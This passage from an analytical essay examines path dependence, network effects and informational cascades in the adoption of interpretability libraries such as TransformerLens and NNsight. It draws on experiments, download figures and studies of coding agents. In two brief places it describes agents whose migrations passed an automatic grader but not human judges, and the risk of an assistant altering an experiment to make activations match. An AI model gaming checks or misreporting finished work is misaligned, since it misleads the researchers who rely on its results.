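|---|---|---|
| Worse, and more expensive to join | 93% | 24% |
| Worse, and cheaper to join | 98% | 33% |
| Better | 99% | 51% |

The head start also had an effect. With the raised payoff, the better platform got 51% of choices when it came first, but only 24% when the more expensive, worse platform came first. The difference is statistically significant, though each figure in the table averages only four or five groups.

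Heggedal and Helland find that the choices fit a simple rule in which people return to whatever has paid them well. Someone who once earned 19 on the worse platform tends to go back to it. A competing explanation is that groups fail to settle on the better platform when it is the riskier choice for someone who doesn't know what the others will do. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform, but Heggedal and Helland point out that its share stayed at around 50 to 60% when it was the riskier choice. In their own experiment, however, groups also failed when the better platform was the safer choice.

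Heggedal and Helland say that these failures are not QWERTY outcomes, because the groups didn't settle on the worse platform. With the raised payoff, participants changed platform between periods 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. But the paper's figures for individual groups suggest some exceptions. In one group, only 2 of the 40 free choices in the last market were for the better platform, so all four people must have been on the worse one in at least eight of the ten periods. In two other groups, this happened in at least six periods. Ten periods are too few to tell whether these groups would have stayed on the worse platform.

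### The three degrees in a research library

Suppose two libraries return the same activations with about the same effort, but use different names for the parts of a network. The field uses the names from whichever library came first. This is first-degree path dependence, in which the early choice leaves nobody worse off. A side-by-side comparison would show the same results and similar working times.

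A library that rewrites every model in its own code could illustrate the second degree. It may suit a field that studies a few small models, but researchers may regret building on it if they later want to study hundreds of large ones. If nobody could reasonably have predicted that change, they didn't choose badly. To judge whether anyone could have, a historian would have to look at what developers and users knew at the time.

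Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. It would occur if the main courses kept teaching one of the library's defaults after tests had shown that it distorts a common analysis, even though a better alternative was ready and the benefits of switching outweighed the drawbacks. It would also occur if the benefits of a joint move to another library outweighed all the drawbacks today and the large laboratories could easily arrange it, but each was waiting for the others.

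The claim that a community has stayed with a worse tool is the hardest to prove because it needs the most evidence. Proving it requires showing that the order of events mattered, that another tool would have been better, that someone knew this or could have found out, and that there was a feasible and worthwhile way to act on it. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, argues that the real question is whether any other institution could have made a better choice. For a library, that institution might be a group of laboratories, or a funder that pays for a comparison before it pays for tutorials, but nobody can observe what it would have chosen.

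A tool that lost early is also hard to judge, as Cowan's reactors are. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that no one can prove or refute the claim that electric cars would have been the better choice around 1900. If laboratories stay with a library that seems worse, a skeptic can always answer that organizing a move must be more trouble than it is worth. A lack of proven cases is therefore only weak evidence that avoidable errors are rare.

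### Why quality may be harder to judge in science

The argument that the better tool will win depends on users being able to tell which one is better. Video recorder buyers noticed if the tape ran out before the end of the film, and participants in the experiments knew how many points each platform would earn them. But a researcher who wants to know which attention heads a model uses for a task has no known correct answer to check against. A wrong result may look as plausible as a right one, as in the failures that Reblitz-Richardson collected.

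The q in the condition at the start of this section must then mean quality as users perceive it. If two libraries differ only in an error that nobody notices, they seem equally good, and any network benefit is enough to keep people on the worse one. Users can easily see speed, clear error messages and good tutorials, so competition should reward these, but it will reward accuracy only if somebody checks it. The behavior that Heggedal and Helland observed may also have a counterpart in research. If a quick method produces publishable results whether or not they are correct, researchers who return to what has brought them success will keep using it. This is an analogy, since the experiment involved students choosing platforms for points.

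Science also has checks that most markets lack. Researchers publish their methods and can earn credit by finding other people's mistakes, and one person with a good test can warn the whole field. Testing whether a library gives faithful access to a model's internals is easy, but checking whether a patching experiment has found the real cause of a model's behavior is much harder. Mistakes about causes could therefore last much longer.

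## What makes an interpretability library costly to leave

TransformerLens began as a public substitute for Garcon, an in-house tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at the AI company Anthropic. Neel Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team. In the TransformerLens README, Nanda describes leaving the company, trying independent research, and finding plenty of excellent free software for using or training models but very little for looking inside them. Nanda wrote the library to fill that gap and modeled its core features on Garcon's interface.

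### The early lead

TransformerLens had an easier start than the tools in Arthur's model, because its first users were probably choosing between the library and writing their own hooks. A professional research team had also already used its design. The early lead therefore owed something to merit and good timing as well as luck.

According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, TransformerLens's code repository dates from 26 August 2022 and nnsight was first released in about October 2023. TransformerLens so had a head start of roughly fourteen months.

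Nanda also gave newcomers something to do with the library. The README links to a getting-started guide, a reading list, a glossary, a list of 200 open problems, and videos in which Nanda walks through papers and does research on camera. According to the README, newcomers can work on many important problems with a small model in a Colab notebook, which runs in a web browser.

Other people soon added their own teaching material. In the winter of 2022, StefanHex, a participant in a training program for AI safety researchers, published a tutorial meant to get readers up to speed in a weekend. Its notebook used TransformerLens. When the notebook ran out of memory and crashed, a reader rewrote it and posted the repaired version.

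The README's gallery opens with eight studies that used the library, and Nanda is an author of five. The list is small and selective, but it suggests that the library first spread through its creator's collaborations.

### Five things that hold users

An established library can keep its users through a course, notebooks, shared names, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and a community that answers questions. Most of these keep users in more than one way. Network effects are the benefits that would disappear if the library had no other users, and switching costs are the work that a perfect conversion program would remove.

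| | Network effect | Switching cost | Improvement through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Graduates can read each other's code | Skills to relearn | Exercises that teachers have corrected |
| Notebooks | Other people's notebooks to copy | Your own notebooks to rewrite | Repairs that readers have made |
| Shared names | Colleagues know which activation you mean | Habits, and scripts that contain the names | Very little |
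| Trained SAEs | Other people's SAEs to download | Your own SAEs to convert or retrain | Faults that users have found and fixed |
| Help community | People who answer questions | Very little | Written answers and fixed bugs |

The course is ARENA, by Callum McDougall. Its chapter on interpretability uses TransformerLens throughout, and the library's README recommends the chapter as "full of snippets to copy". Students first write GPT-2 from scratch, then learn the library by studying induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Later they use activation patching and direct logit attribution to reproduce the name-mover study described above. A student therefore learns the library, the field's vocabulary and its standard methods together, and may not distinguish between them.

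McDougall called TransformerLens "invaluable" to the creation of the ARENA course in a comment on a 2025 Manifund appeal for donations to maintain the library. Switching the course to another library would also be hard, because it would mean rewriting every exercise and solution.

Shared names are the closest thing here to a pure network effect, because any names would work as long as everyone used the same ones. In TransformerLens, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` refers to the activation that enters a model's first layer, whichever model the user has loaded. Larson replaced this name with `blocks.0.hook_in` in version 3.0 but kept the old one working so that existing notebooks would still run. A rival library can also offer uniform names, as NNsight does since Dumas added them, but a colleague's old notebooks will still use the TransformerLens names.

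Trained SAEs make it harder for researchers to change formats. To train one, a researcher has to run a model on a large amount of text and fit the SAE to the activations, so it's much easier to download one that somebody else has trained. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists downloading and analyzing such SAEs among the library's main uses. Each SAE fits the activations at a particular place in a particular model. An SAE trained on a model with processed weights may fit the activations of the unprocessed model badly, so researchers may keep using the old defaults even after the code that set them is gone.

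File format ties people to SAELens more than to TransformerLens. TransformerLens briefly had SAE code, but Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* announced its removal and sent users to SAELens. Format is also a fairly weak reason to stay, because a basic SAE is a few tables of numbers that a short script can rearrange for another library. Training takes most of the compute, and users don't have to repeat it if the new library returns the same activations.

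If a library's other users left, its help community would disappear first. According to its README, TransformerLens users can join a Slack group for open-source interpretability research, where maintainer Bryce Meyer answers questions. NNsight has its own forum and chat server. Its shared servers, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), also give it a network effect that TransformerLens lacks, because each compatible server makes NNsight more useful to people who already know it. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a similar cluster in Europe, which its developers chose to make compatible with NDIF and NNsight.

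A library doesn't improve through use as automatically as the theory suggests. Larson writes that before version 3.0, each new type of model took a lot of work to add, and requests for specific models kept piling up. The number of requests grew with the number of users, but the number of people able to meet them did not. Meyer's appeal on Manifund asked for $10,000 for two months of work and $3,000 for an assistant. Nanda, who had already paid for two months, wrote there that he often heard complaints about the problem the new version was meant to solve.

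The complaints show that users noticed this fault, unlike the silent errors described earlier. But complaints from people who keep using a tool aren't enough to tell whether they are locked in.

Switching costs and network effects also affect different people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher would need 10 hours to learn a new library and 2 hours to rewrite each of five old notebooks worth keeping, and that the new library would save 15 minutes per experiment. Switching would take 20 hours, which the researcher would recover after 80 experiments. A newcomer who knows neither library has nothing to rewrite and has to spend the 10 hours either way. Switching costs alone therefore can't keep a field on one library if many new people join each year. The newcomers also have to choose that library, because of the course, the notebooks and the colleagues who already use it.

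### How many people use each library

The usual measure is downloads from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. DepScope lists 19,350 weekly downloads for transformer-lens and 18,241 for sae-lens in about May 2026, and 6,807 for nnsight in March 2026.

GitHub, where developers publish code, also shows how many people have starred, or publicly bookmarked, a project. Ecosyste.ms recorded 954 stars for TransformerLens in May 2024 and 155 for NNsight at about the same time. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* page later showed 951 for NNsight.

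| | TransformerLens | SAELens | NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI downloads in a week, spring 2026 | 19,350 | 18,241 | 6,807 |
| GitHub stars, mid-2024 | 954 | – | 155 |
| GitHub stars, later count | over 2,900 | 313 (April 2025) | 951 (about mid-2026) |

A third measure is how much code depends on a library. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, supporting Meyer's funding appeal on Manifund in 2025, counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. A dependent repository is better evidence of use than a star, but Ali was arguing for a donation, and abandoned repositories still count.

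SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens normally installs both, and their download figures overlap. If every SAELens download also fetched TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's 19,350 weekly downloads would have another cause. The true number is probably much higher, because an installer doesn't download a package that is already on the machine. But a researcher who installs SAELens to look at a few SAEs can add to the TransformerLens count without ever using TransformerLens.

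A library's download count doesn't show how many people use it, either. Someone who sets up a new rented machine every morning may download the library each time. According to PyPI Stats, some organizations keep a full copy of PyPI and download every new version of every package. Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* page listed 132 versions of SAELens in April 2025, and DepScope counted 239 about a year later. If the download figures include these copies, frequent releases have inflated SAELens's figure. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives a query that excludes the copies by counting only downloads made with pip, the standard installer.

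Download counts don't include installs straight from GitHub, which is how StefanHex's notebook originally installed TransformerLens. Such installs may also explain why, in figures from April 2025, the SAE library dictionary-learning had only 194 downloads in a month against 16,800 for SAELens, though it had 253 stars against 313.

Despite their faults, the figures show that NNsight has kept attracting newcomers. Its downloads rose about tenfold, from 2,970 a month in mid-2024 to 6,807 a week in March 2026. TransformerLens had about six times as many stars as NNsight in 2024, but only roughly three times as many by the later counts. In Arthur's simplest model, a library attracts no more newcomers once a rival's lead has passed the threshold. Either the field never reached that point, or the two libraries serve different needs and many people use both.

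### Which models researchers study

The difficulty of leaving a library can also affect which models get attention. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for signs of this by recording the largest open model studied in each of 184 papers from a review of interpretability research. They compared the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing earns about 25%.

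Much better open models were available by then, but 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 still studied only models that scored below 40%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering barriers may be part of the reason. A laboratory with the best graphics processors could run a 70-billion-parameter model. A 530-billion-parameter model needed about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines, and researchers had to make their experiment's code work across all of them.

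TransformerLens's maintainers describe a similar barrier. Meyer said version 2 supported about 200 models, and Larson says that support for new models lagged behind the field. Someone who had learned the library and wanted to study a newer model had to wait, add the model or use another tool, so it was easiest to stay with an older one.

But researchers also have good scientific reasons to study small models. They are easier to analyze, and results on GPT-2 can be compared with many earlier results on the same model. In his README, Nanda describes the usefulness of small models as one of the field's attractions. The survey didn't record researchers' reasons or which libraries they used, and it came from the developers of NNsight, who had built the library to remove the barriers they were describing. It's decent evidence that the gap existed in 2024 but weak evidence about what caused it.

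### Coding assistants and the choice of a library

Researchers now leave much of their programming to language models, so a model's habits can decide which library a project uses. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, but the models used it in responses to 192 of those 305. They used pandas, an established library for handling tables, in 58% of tasks. They never used Polars, a newer library for the same kind of work that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast.

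Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other prompts, so the original prompt's instruction to use an external library doesn't seem to explain the result. They call it surprising that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, but the reference solutions used only 34. A solution may also be good even if it uses NumPy unnecessarily.

The study also asked the models which tools they would recommend for a set of larger projects. For programming languages, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. So when a model uses a popular tool, we can't assume that it has compared the options and would recommend that tool if asked. If many researchers accept the code their assistants write, a field could converge on one library without any person or model having judged it the best.

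AI coding assistants may also be better at using popular tools. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages, and separately tested AI coding tools on building applications. Success rates were significantly higher for mainstream languages and frameworks than for niche ones. Gu and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which models have more public code to train on for popular tools, get better at using them, and so lead more people to choose them. They measured the difference in success but not the loop, and they say it's still unclear how much AI adds to the advantages popular tools already had.

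If the loop exists, it resembles improvement through use, because the training data would remain even if people stopped using the library. That data can also become outdated. Years of public TransformerLens code load models with a call that version 3.0 deprecates, so an assistant that learned from this code may keep writing the old call.

Library developers are trying to influence coding agents directly. NNsight's November 2026 release offers instructions that agents can install, and its page presents them as a way to give an agent up-to-date knowledge. A third-party instruction file for agents that use TransformerLens opens by calling it "the de facto standard library" for this kind of research on GPT-style models. From that description, an agent can learn that other people use the library, but not whether its results are right.

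DepScope, which describes itself as "package intelligence for AI agents", builds popularity into its ratings. It gives TransformerLens a health score of 75 out of 100 and NNsight 66. Popularity accounts for four points of that gap and maintenance for the other five. DepScope rates both libraries as safe to use, and it is unknown how many agents consult it. But an agent that chose TransformerLens for its higher score would be choosing it partly because it was already more popular, and would add to that lead.

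Agents behave differently when they work on an existing project. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents proposed to public projects. The agents imported libraries in 29.5% of these sets and used 3,988 different external packages, far more than the models in the earlier study. They added a package the project didn't already list in only 1.3% of the sets.

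Twist and Zhang see this variety as a sign that agents choose less narrowly. The 1.3% suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents mostly used whatever the projects had already chosen. More than 1,800 projects in four programming languages naturally use many different libraries. When agents did add dependencies, much of the variety came from a few cases where they set up new projects.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) supports this reading with an experiment on coding style. The experiment gave four agents six small choices between two options, such as whether to identify records by whole numbers. In a project with no precedent, all four favored the same option for each choice. When the existing code consistently used the other option, they followed that precedent in 359 of 360 trials. If agents treat libraries the same way, they will keep each laboratory on the library it already uses, whether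 that is TransformerLens or NNsight, and their own preferences will matter mostly at the start of a new project.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned study that may provide a direct test. The study will tell agents to use an external library without saying which. It will count their choices as concentrated if, for most decision points, a single library gets more than half of the selections and is the favorite across different tools.

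### Coding assistants and the cost of switching

The same assistants can make it easier to leave. In *Using LLMs for Library Migration*, Islam, Jha and colleagues (2025) collected 321 cases in which developers had replaced one Python library with another, and could run 314 of them. They had three models from 2024 redo the migrations and compared the results with the developers' code. For projects with tests, they also checked whether the new code passed the tests that the developers' version had passed.

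| Model | Individual changes correct | Whole migration correct | Same tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 89% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 49% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 64% |

The gap between the first two columns comes from small errors adding up. The average migration involved about nine changes. If each has a 94% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all nine will be right only 57% of the time. (The exact match with GPT-4o's result is partly luck, since the migrations varied in size.)

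A follow-up, *MIGRATELIB* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025), presents a tool that finds the files to change, has GPT-4o rewrite them, runs the project's tests and repairs some common faults. On 717 new migrations in 175 applications with thorough tests, the tool completed 32% without human help. The researchers tried to finish 43 of the incomplete migrations by hand and succeeded with 24, making only 27% of the changes in those themselves. *MigMate* (2026), which brings migration into a code editor, left developers an average of 14% of the changes in the cases it didn't complete.

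Newer agents have taken on much larger jobs. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tests them on moving entire projects, such as the database SQLite, to a different language, framework, platform or set of build tools. Of the 340 attempts that did migrate the project, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them. In another 30 attempts, the software still worked, but the agents had not migrated it.

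*XStack* (November 2026) is closer to research code because it tests agents on migrating entire machine-learning projects. The agents succeeded in 30 of 140 attempts, rising to 44 after a second round in which those that had failed could match the recipe of the experiment being graded. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts in the first round. An automatic grader had passed 58 of the first-round attempts, but judges rejected 28 of those, so code that passes a test may still not be the migration the user asked for.

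None of these studies of library choice or migration tested an interpretability library. Moving a notebook from TransformerLens to NNsight is a far smaller job than moving SQLite, and probably closer to the cases Islam and colleagues studied, which even models from 2024 handled fairly well. A researcher can also run the old and new notebooks on the same sentence and compare the activations, a check that most software lacks.

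This check has to account for weight processing. If only one notebook uses it, the activations will differ, and an assistant might try to remove the difference by changing something that matters to the experiment.

In the earlier invented example, the researcher needed 20 hours to switch, half of them for rewriting notebooks. If an assistant rewrites the notebooks and the researcher spends half an hour checking each one, the total drops to 12.5 hours, and the researcher recovers that time after 50 experiments instead of 80. Most of the remaining time goes to learning the new library, and an assistant that writes the code may reduce that too. But a researcher who can't read the code will have trouble noticing when it measures the wrong thing.

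Easy conversion between libraries could also weaken the network effect. A colleague's notebook gives someone a reason to stay with a library only if it's a nuisance to run in another. If an assistant can reliably translate the notebook in a minute, users of both libraries in effect belong to one network. But assistants can also help the established library. Larson is building a tool that uses the language model Claude to draft the code TransformerLens needs for each new type of model, which would remove one of the main reasons its users had for leaving.

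## When researchers copy each other's choice

If an assistant could translate any notebook in a minute, compatibility would give researchers little reason to share a library. They might still all choose the same one, because newcomers take other people's choices as a sign that a library is good. In an informational cascade, each person follows the earlier choosers and ignores their own evidence.

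Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two neighboring restaurants and 100 diners. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Each diner also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favor B. The one diner with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner has a tip for B but can work out that the first had one for A. The two tips cancel out, leaving the slight initial preference for A, so the second diner goes there too.

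The second person would have gone to A whichever tip they had, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and reasons the same way. All 100 people eat at A, even though their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. The food doesn't improve as more people eat there, so this is not a network effect.

### The first three choosers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often a group ends up on the wrong option. Its model can be applied to two libraries, A and B, one of which gives more accurate results. Before any tests, each is equally likely to be the better one. Researchers choose one at a time, and each first runs a private test that picks out the better library 70% of the time. They can see which library each earlier researcher chose, but not their test results.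 They gain nothing from using the same library as others, and they toss a coin when the evidence is balanced.

The first researcher has only their own test to go on. If it favors A, they choose A, and everyone can infer the result.

The second researcher also chooses A if their test favors A. If it favors B, the two results cancel out, so the researcher tosses a coin. Choosing B therefore proves that their test favored B, but choosing A is weaker evidence that it favored A, because the choice may have come from the coin toss.

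If the first two chose differently, their results cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. If both chose A, the third has to weigh those choices against their own test. Two choices of A are likely if A really is better:

- Both tests are right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).
- The first is right, the second is wrong and the coin lands on A 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5).

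That makes 59.5%. If B is better, the same calculation gives 19.5%. Two choices of A therefore count about 3.05 to 1 in A's favor, while a single test that favors B counts only 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1, in B's favor. Even if the third researcher's test favors B, there is a 57% chance that A is better, so they choose A. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have chosen A whatever the test showed, so the fourth and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

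### A long line of copiers and a small vote

After two choices, the group has a 59.5% chance of being in a cascade on the better library and a 19.5% chance of being in one on the worse library. The remaining 21% of the time, the first two disagree and the process starts again. The cascade is therefore wrong 19.5/79 of the time, or about 25%. In general, if each test is right with probability p, the chance of a wrong cascade is

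(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A majority vote of 101 researchers who each ran their own test and didn't see anyone else's choice would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. (The exact figure is about once in 77,000.) Even three independent voters do better than any number of copiers:

| Each test is right | One researcher alone is wrong | A long line of copiers is wrong | A majority of three independent voters is wrong |
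|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 35% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The copiers do badly because almost none of them add evidence. When the thousandth researcher arrives, the odds in favor of the common library are still 3.05 to 1. Two published test results in its favor would give odds of 5.4 to 1. A library with a thousand users may therefore have no more evidence behind it than the judgments of its first two or three users. A newcomer who thinks all thousand chose independently will be far too confident in it.

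A majority vote among researchers is good evidence of which library is best only if they make their mistakes independently. If 101 researchers copy the same faulty test from a tutorial, they will all make the same mistake, and their combined vote is no better evidence than one person's.

Copying can also make individuals more accurate while making the group less accurate. In the example, people late in the line are right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if they relied on their own tests. Frey and van de Rijt tested this in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, using questions with right answers. In one session, the majority was right on 24 of 25 questions when people answered independently, but on only 17 when they could see earlier answers. Seeing earlier answers led to fewer correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie.

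### Why cascades break easily

Under network effects, each new user makes a tool harder to leave, but a cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public signal slightly less informative than one person's private signal can break a cascade, even one that millions of people have joined.

Suppose a thousand researchers use A and someone publishes a test, also right 70% of the time, that favors B. The odds for A drop from 3.05 to 1.31. Each newcomer now chooses the library their own test favors, so others can again infer test results from choices. The group may still go back to A, but only after more evidence.

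Repeated public tests help a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private tests are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person joins a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if one public result appears per thousand people on average, and to 98% if ten do.

They cite a village in New Mexico as a possible example. Farmers there began planting a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse.

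Another of their examples, tonsillectomy, lasted much longer. For decades, doctors more or less routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Such a large difference suggests that doctors were following local opinion. But if this was a cascade, it wasn't very fragile in practice, perhaps because good evidence was slow to reach doctors or because training and habit also kept the operation going.

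A network effect can also follow a cascade. A few early choices may start a cascade that gives one library its lead, and by the time someone publishes evidence against it, users may share too many notebooks that depend on it to switch. The evidence would have ended the cascade, but users still benefit from using the same library as each other.

### Whether people copy as much as the theory predicts

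In laboratory tests, people usually give their own evidence more weight than they should under the model. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own signal, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they gave up their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. In the library example, the third researcher faces odds of only 1.31 to 1, so a typical participant would have stuck with B. This leaves the individual slightly worse off on average, but gives everyone later in the line some new evidence.

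A group can undo an early mistake even when its members influence each other. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed an experiment by Goeree and colleagues in which people guessed which of two urns a colored ball had come from. Participants guessed wrong 77% of the time when about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, and 57% of the time when 64% were wrong. The wrong majority therefore tended to shrink as more people guessed.

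In van de Rijt's experiment, participants chose between two options, such as two wallpapers, two songs or two election candidates. In one version, he gave the less attractive option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10. After about 3,500 people had chosen, the more attractive option was ahead in all seven pairs.

In an online experiment with 100 people per group, Frey and van de Rijt found that groups corrected early mistakes on easy questions. But groups that started with a wrong majority on a difficult question never corrected the mistake, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute.

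*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the difference. Suppose 45% of people choose A and 55% choose B when the two are equally popular, a gap of 10 percentage points. Some people pick whichever option is ahead, however small its lead. If A's share of new choices jumps by more than 10 points when A moves from just behind to just ahead, A can keep a majority indefinitely. With a jump of 20 points, 55% of newcomers choose A once it is slightly ahead. A's lead lasts, but A doesn't take the whole market as it would in Arthur's model.

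Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this against three earlier experiments. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one run for 27 of the 28 questions where the jump was larger than the gap, and for 5 of the 29 where it wasn't. They estimated the jumps from the same experiments, but a separate analysis that held back some of the data gave similar results. The less appealing option was the one fewer people chose on their own, so it was sometimes the right answer.

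For libraries, this suggests that copying matters most when researchers find it hard to tell two libraries apart.

### The Music Lab experiments

Nobody can rerun the history of interpretability to see whether another library would have won. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did something similar with music. The researchers' website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it and could then download it for free. A total of 14,341 people took part in two consecutive experiments in 2004 and 2005.

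The website randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so differences between them came from chance and from people's influence on each other. A song's downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality.

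The songs appeared in a random order in the first experiment, but in the second, the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded. Salganik and colleagues found that popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

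Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but the sorted list also put popular songs at the top of the page. Some visitors may have clicked on the songs they saw first, without taking the download counts as evidence of quality. A library that comes first in a course or in search results may benefit in the same way.

Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and the later half matched quality better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the correlation between a song's rank in a world and its rank in the independent group was 0.57 to 0.69 for the earlier downloads and 0.73 to 0.81 for the later ones. A comparable sample of uninfluenced downloads gave 0.79, so hardly any distortion was left. In the second experiment, the later correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, against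 0.75 for uninfluenced downloads, so considerable distortion remained in some worlds with sorted lists.

Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors had too many songs to try and missed some of the best ones. Half of all visitors listened to no more than one song. If Van de Rijt is right, the counts did some good by helping later visitors find songs worth hearing, who still decided by ear whether to download them.

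*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a sequel by Salganik and Watts with 12,207 participants, tested what happens when the download counts are false. After a starting period, Salganik and Watts reversed the ranking in two of the worlds, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular, the second most popular the count of the 47th, and so on. They then added new downloads to the false counts.

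For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The best songs eventually recovered, but popularity matched quality less well overall. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, perhaps because visitors who began with poor songs gave up sooner.

Van de Rijt also reanalyzed this experiment by pairing the songs whose counts had been swapped. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had put the worse song ahead. That song's lead then shrank in all 20 pairs, in both worlds. The second half of visitors after the swap downloaded the originally most popular song 75 times in one world and 99 times in the other, compared with 74 and 58 times for the song that had taken its place. A false lead can therefore last for hundreds of visitors even as it shrinks.

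### From songs to software

The Music Lab experiments support the idea that visible popularity affects what people try. Researchers see a library's GitHub stars and download counts much as visitors saw how often each song had been downloaded. The experiments also show why it is risky to explain a library's success by its good features. The winning songs in any one world would have seemed the obvious winners, but other songs did well in other worlds.

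But a song can't be correct or incorrect. These experiments measured its quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. A library can return the wrong activation even if everyone who tries it likes it. Visitors to Music Lab could also tell within minutes whether they liked a song. If trying a library doesn't reveal its errors, the correction that van de Rijt found can't happen.

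Compatibility also didn't matter in Music Lab. Visitors could download a different song without rewriting anything, and they lost nothing when others chose differently. Van de Rijt excludes cases where popularity itself makes an option more valuable, as it does for a shared library. An early lead should therefore last longer in software than it did in Music Lab.

In other respects, researchers are better placed to correct a mistake, because they can discuss their choices and see each other's evidence, such as a bug report with code that reproduces an error. Music Lab visitors couldn't discuss the songs with each other on the site, and people in the cascade model see only each other's choices.

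### Copying someone who has checked

Copying is often reasonable. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that few people have carefully examined the evidence that the earth is round, and that even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory. If one researcher has spent weeks testing a library and reaches the right verdict 99% of the time, a newcomer whose quick test is right 70% of the time should follow that verdict. If everyone does so, 99% of such groups end up with the better library, even though each group's consensus rests on one researcher's judgment.

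Copying someone who is only slightly better informed can make a group less accurate. If the first person to choose is right 71% of the time and everyone else's own test is right 70% of the time, the second person does best to copy the first. So does everyone after them, and the group is right 71% of the time. If the first person is right only 69% of the time, the second relies on their own test instead, and their choice reveals its result. Because people keep using their own evidence, the group ends up right about 80% of the time.

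Early users of TransformerLens had some reason to defer to Nanda, who had modeled it on Anthropic's in-house tool. That origin was good evidence that the design was practical, but weaker evidence that each default was right for a particular experiment or that activation patching supported a particular conclusion. Users can reasonably defer to an expert on what the expert has checked, but the expert may have tested the activations thoroughly and never tested a method that the library makes easy to run.

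A field can keep some of the advantages of both copying and independent judgment if people form their own views before seeing each other's. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor about the first. Frey and van de Rijt note that groups whose members vote independently do even better if the members then revise their votes after seeing the others'. Two laboratories could likewise test a library separately before comparing results. Each would have to run its own tests, though, and much of the benefit would go to researchers who choose later.

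## What agreement that a method is correct would require

A newcomer who sees that most of a field uses one method would like to know whether the field has found out that the method works. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that someone who can't check a claim may believe it because the experts agree on it only if shared knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. People make the same kind of inference in everyday life when they hear squeaking in the kitchen, find chewed cheese, see a hole under the cupboard and conclude that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three.

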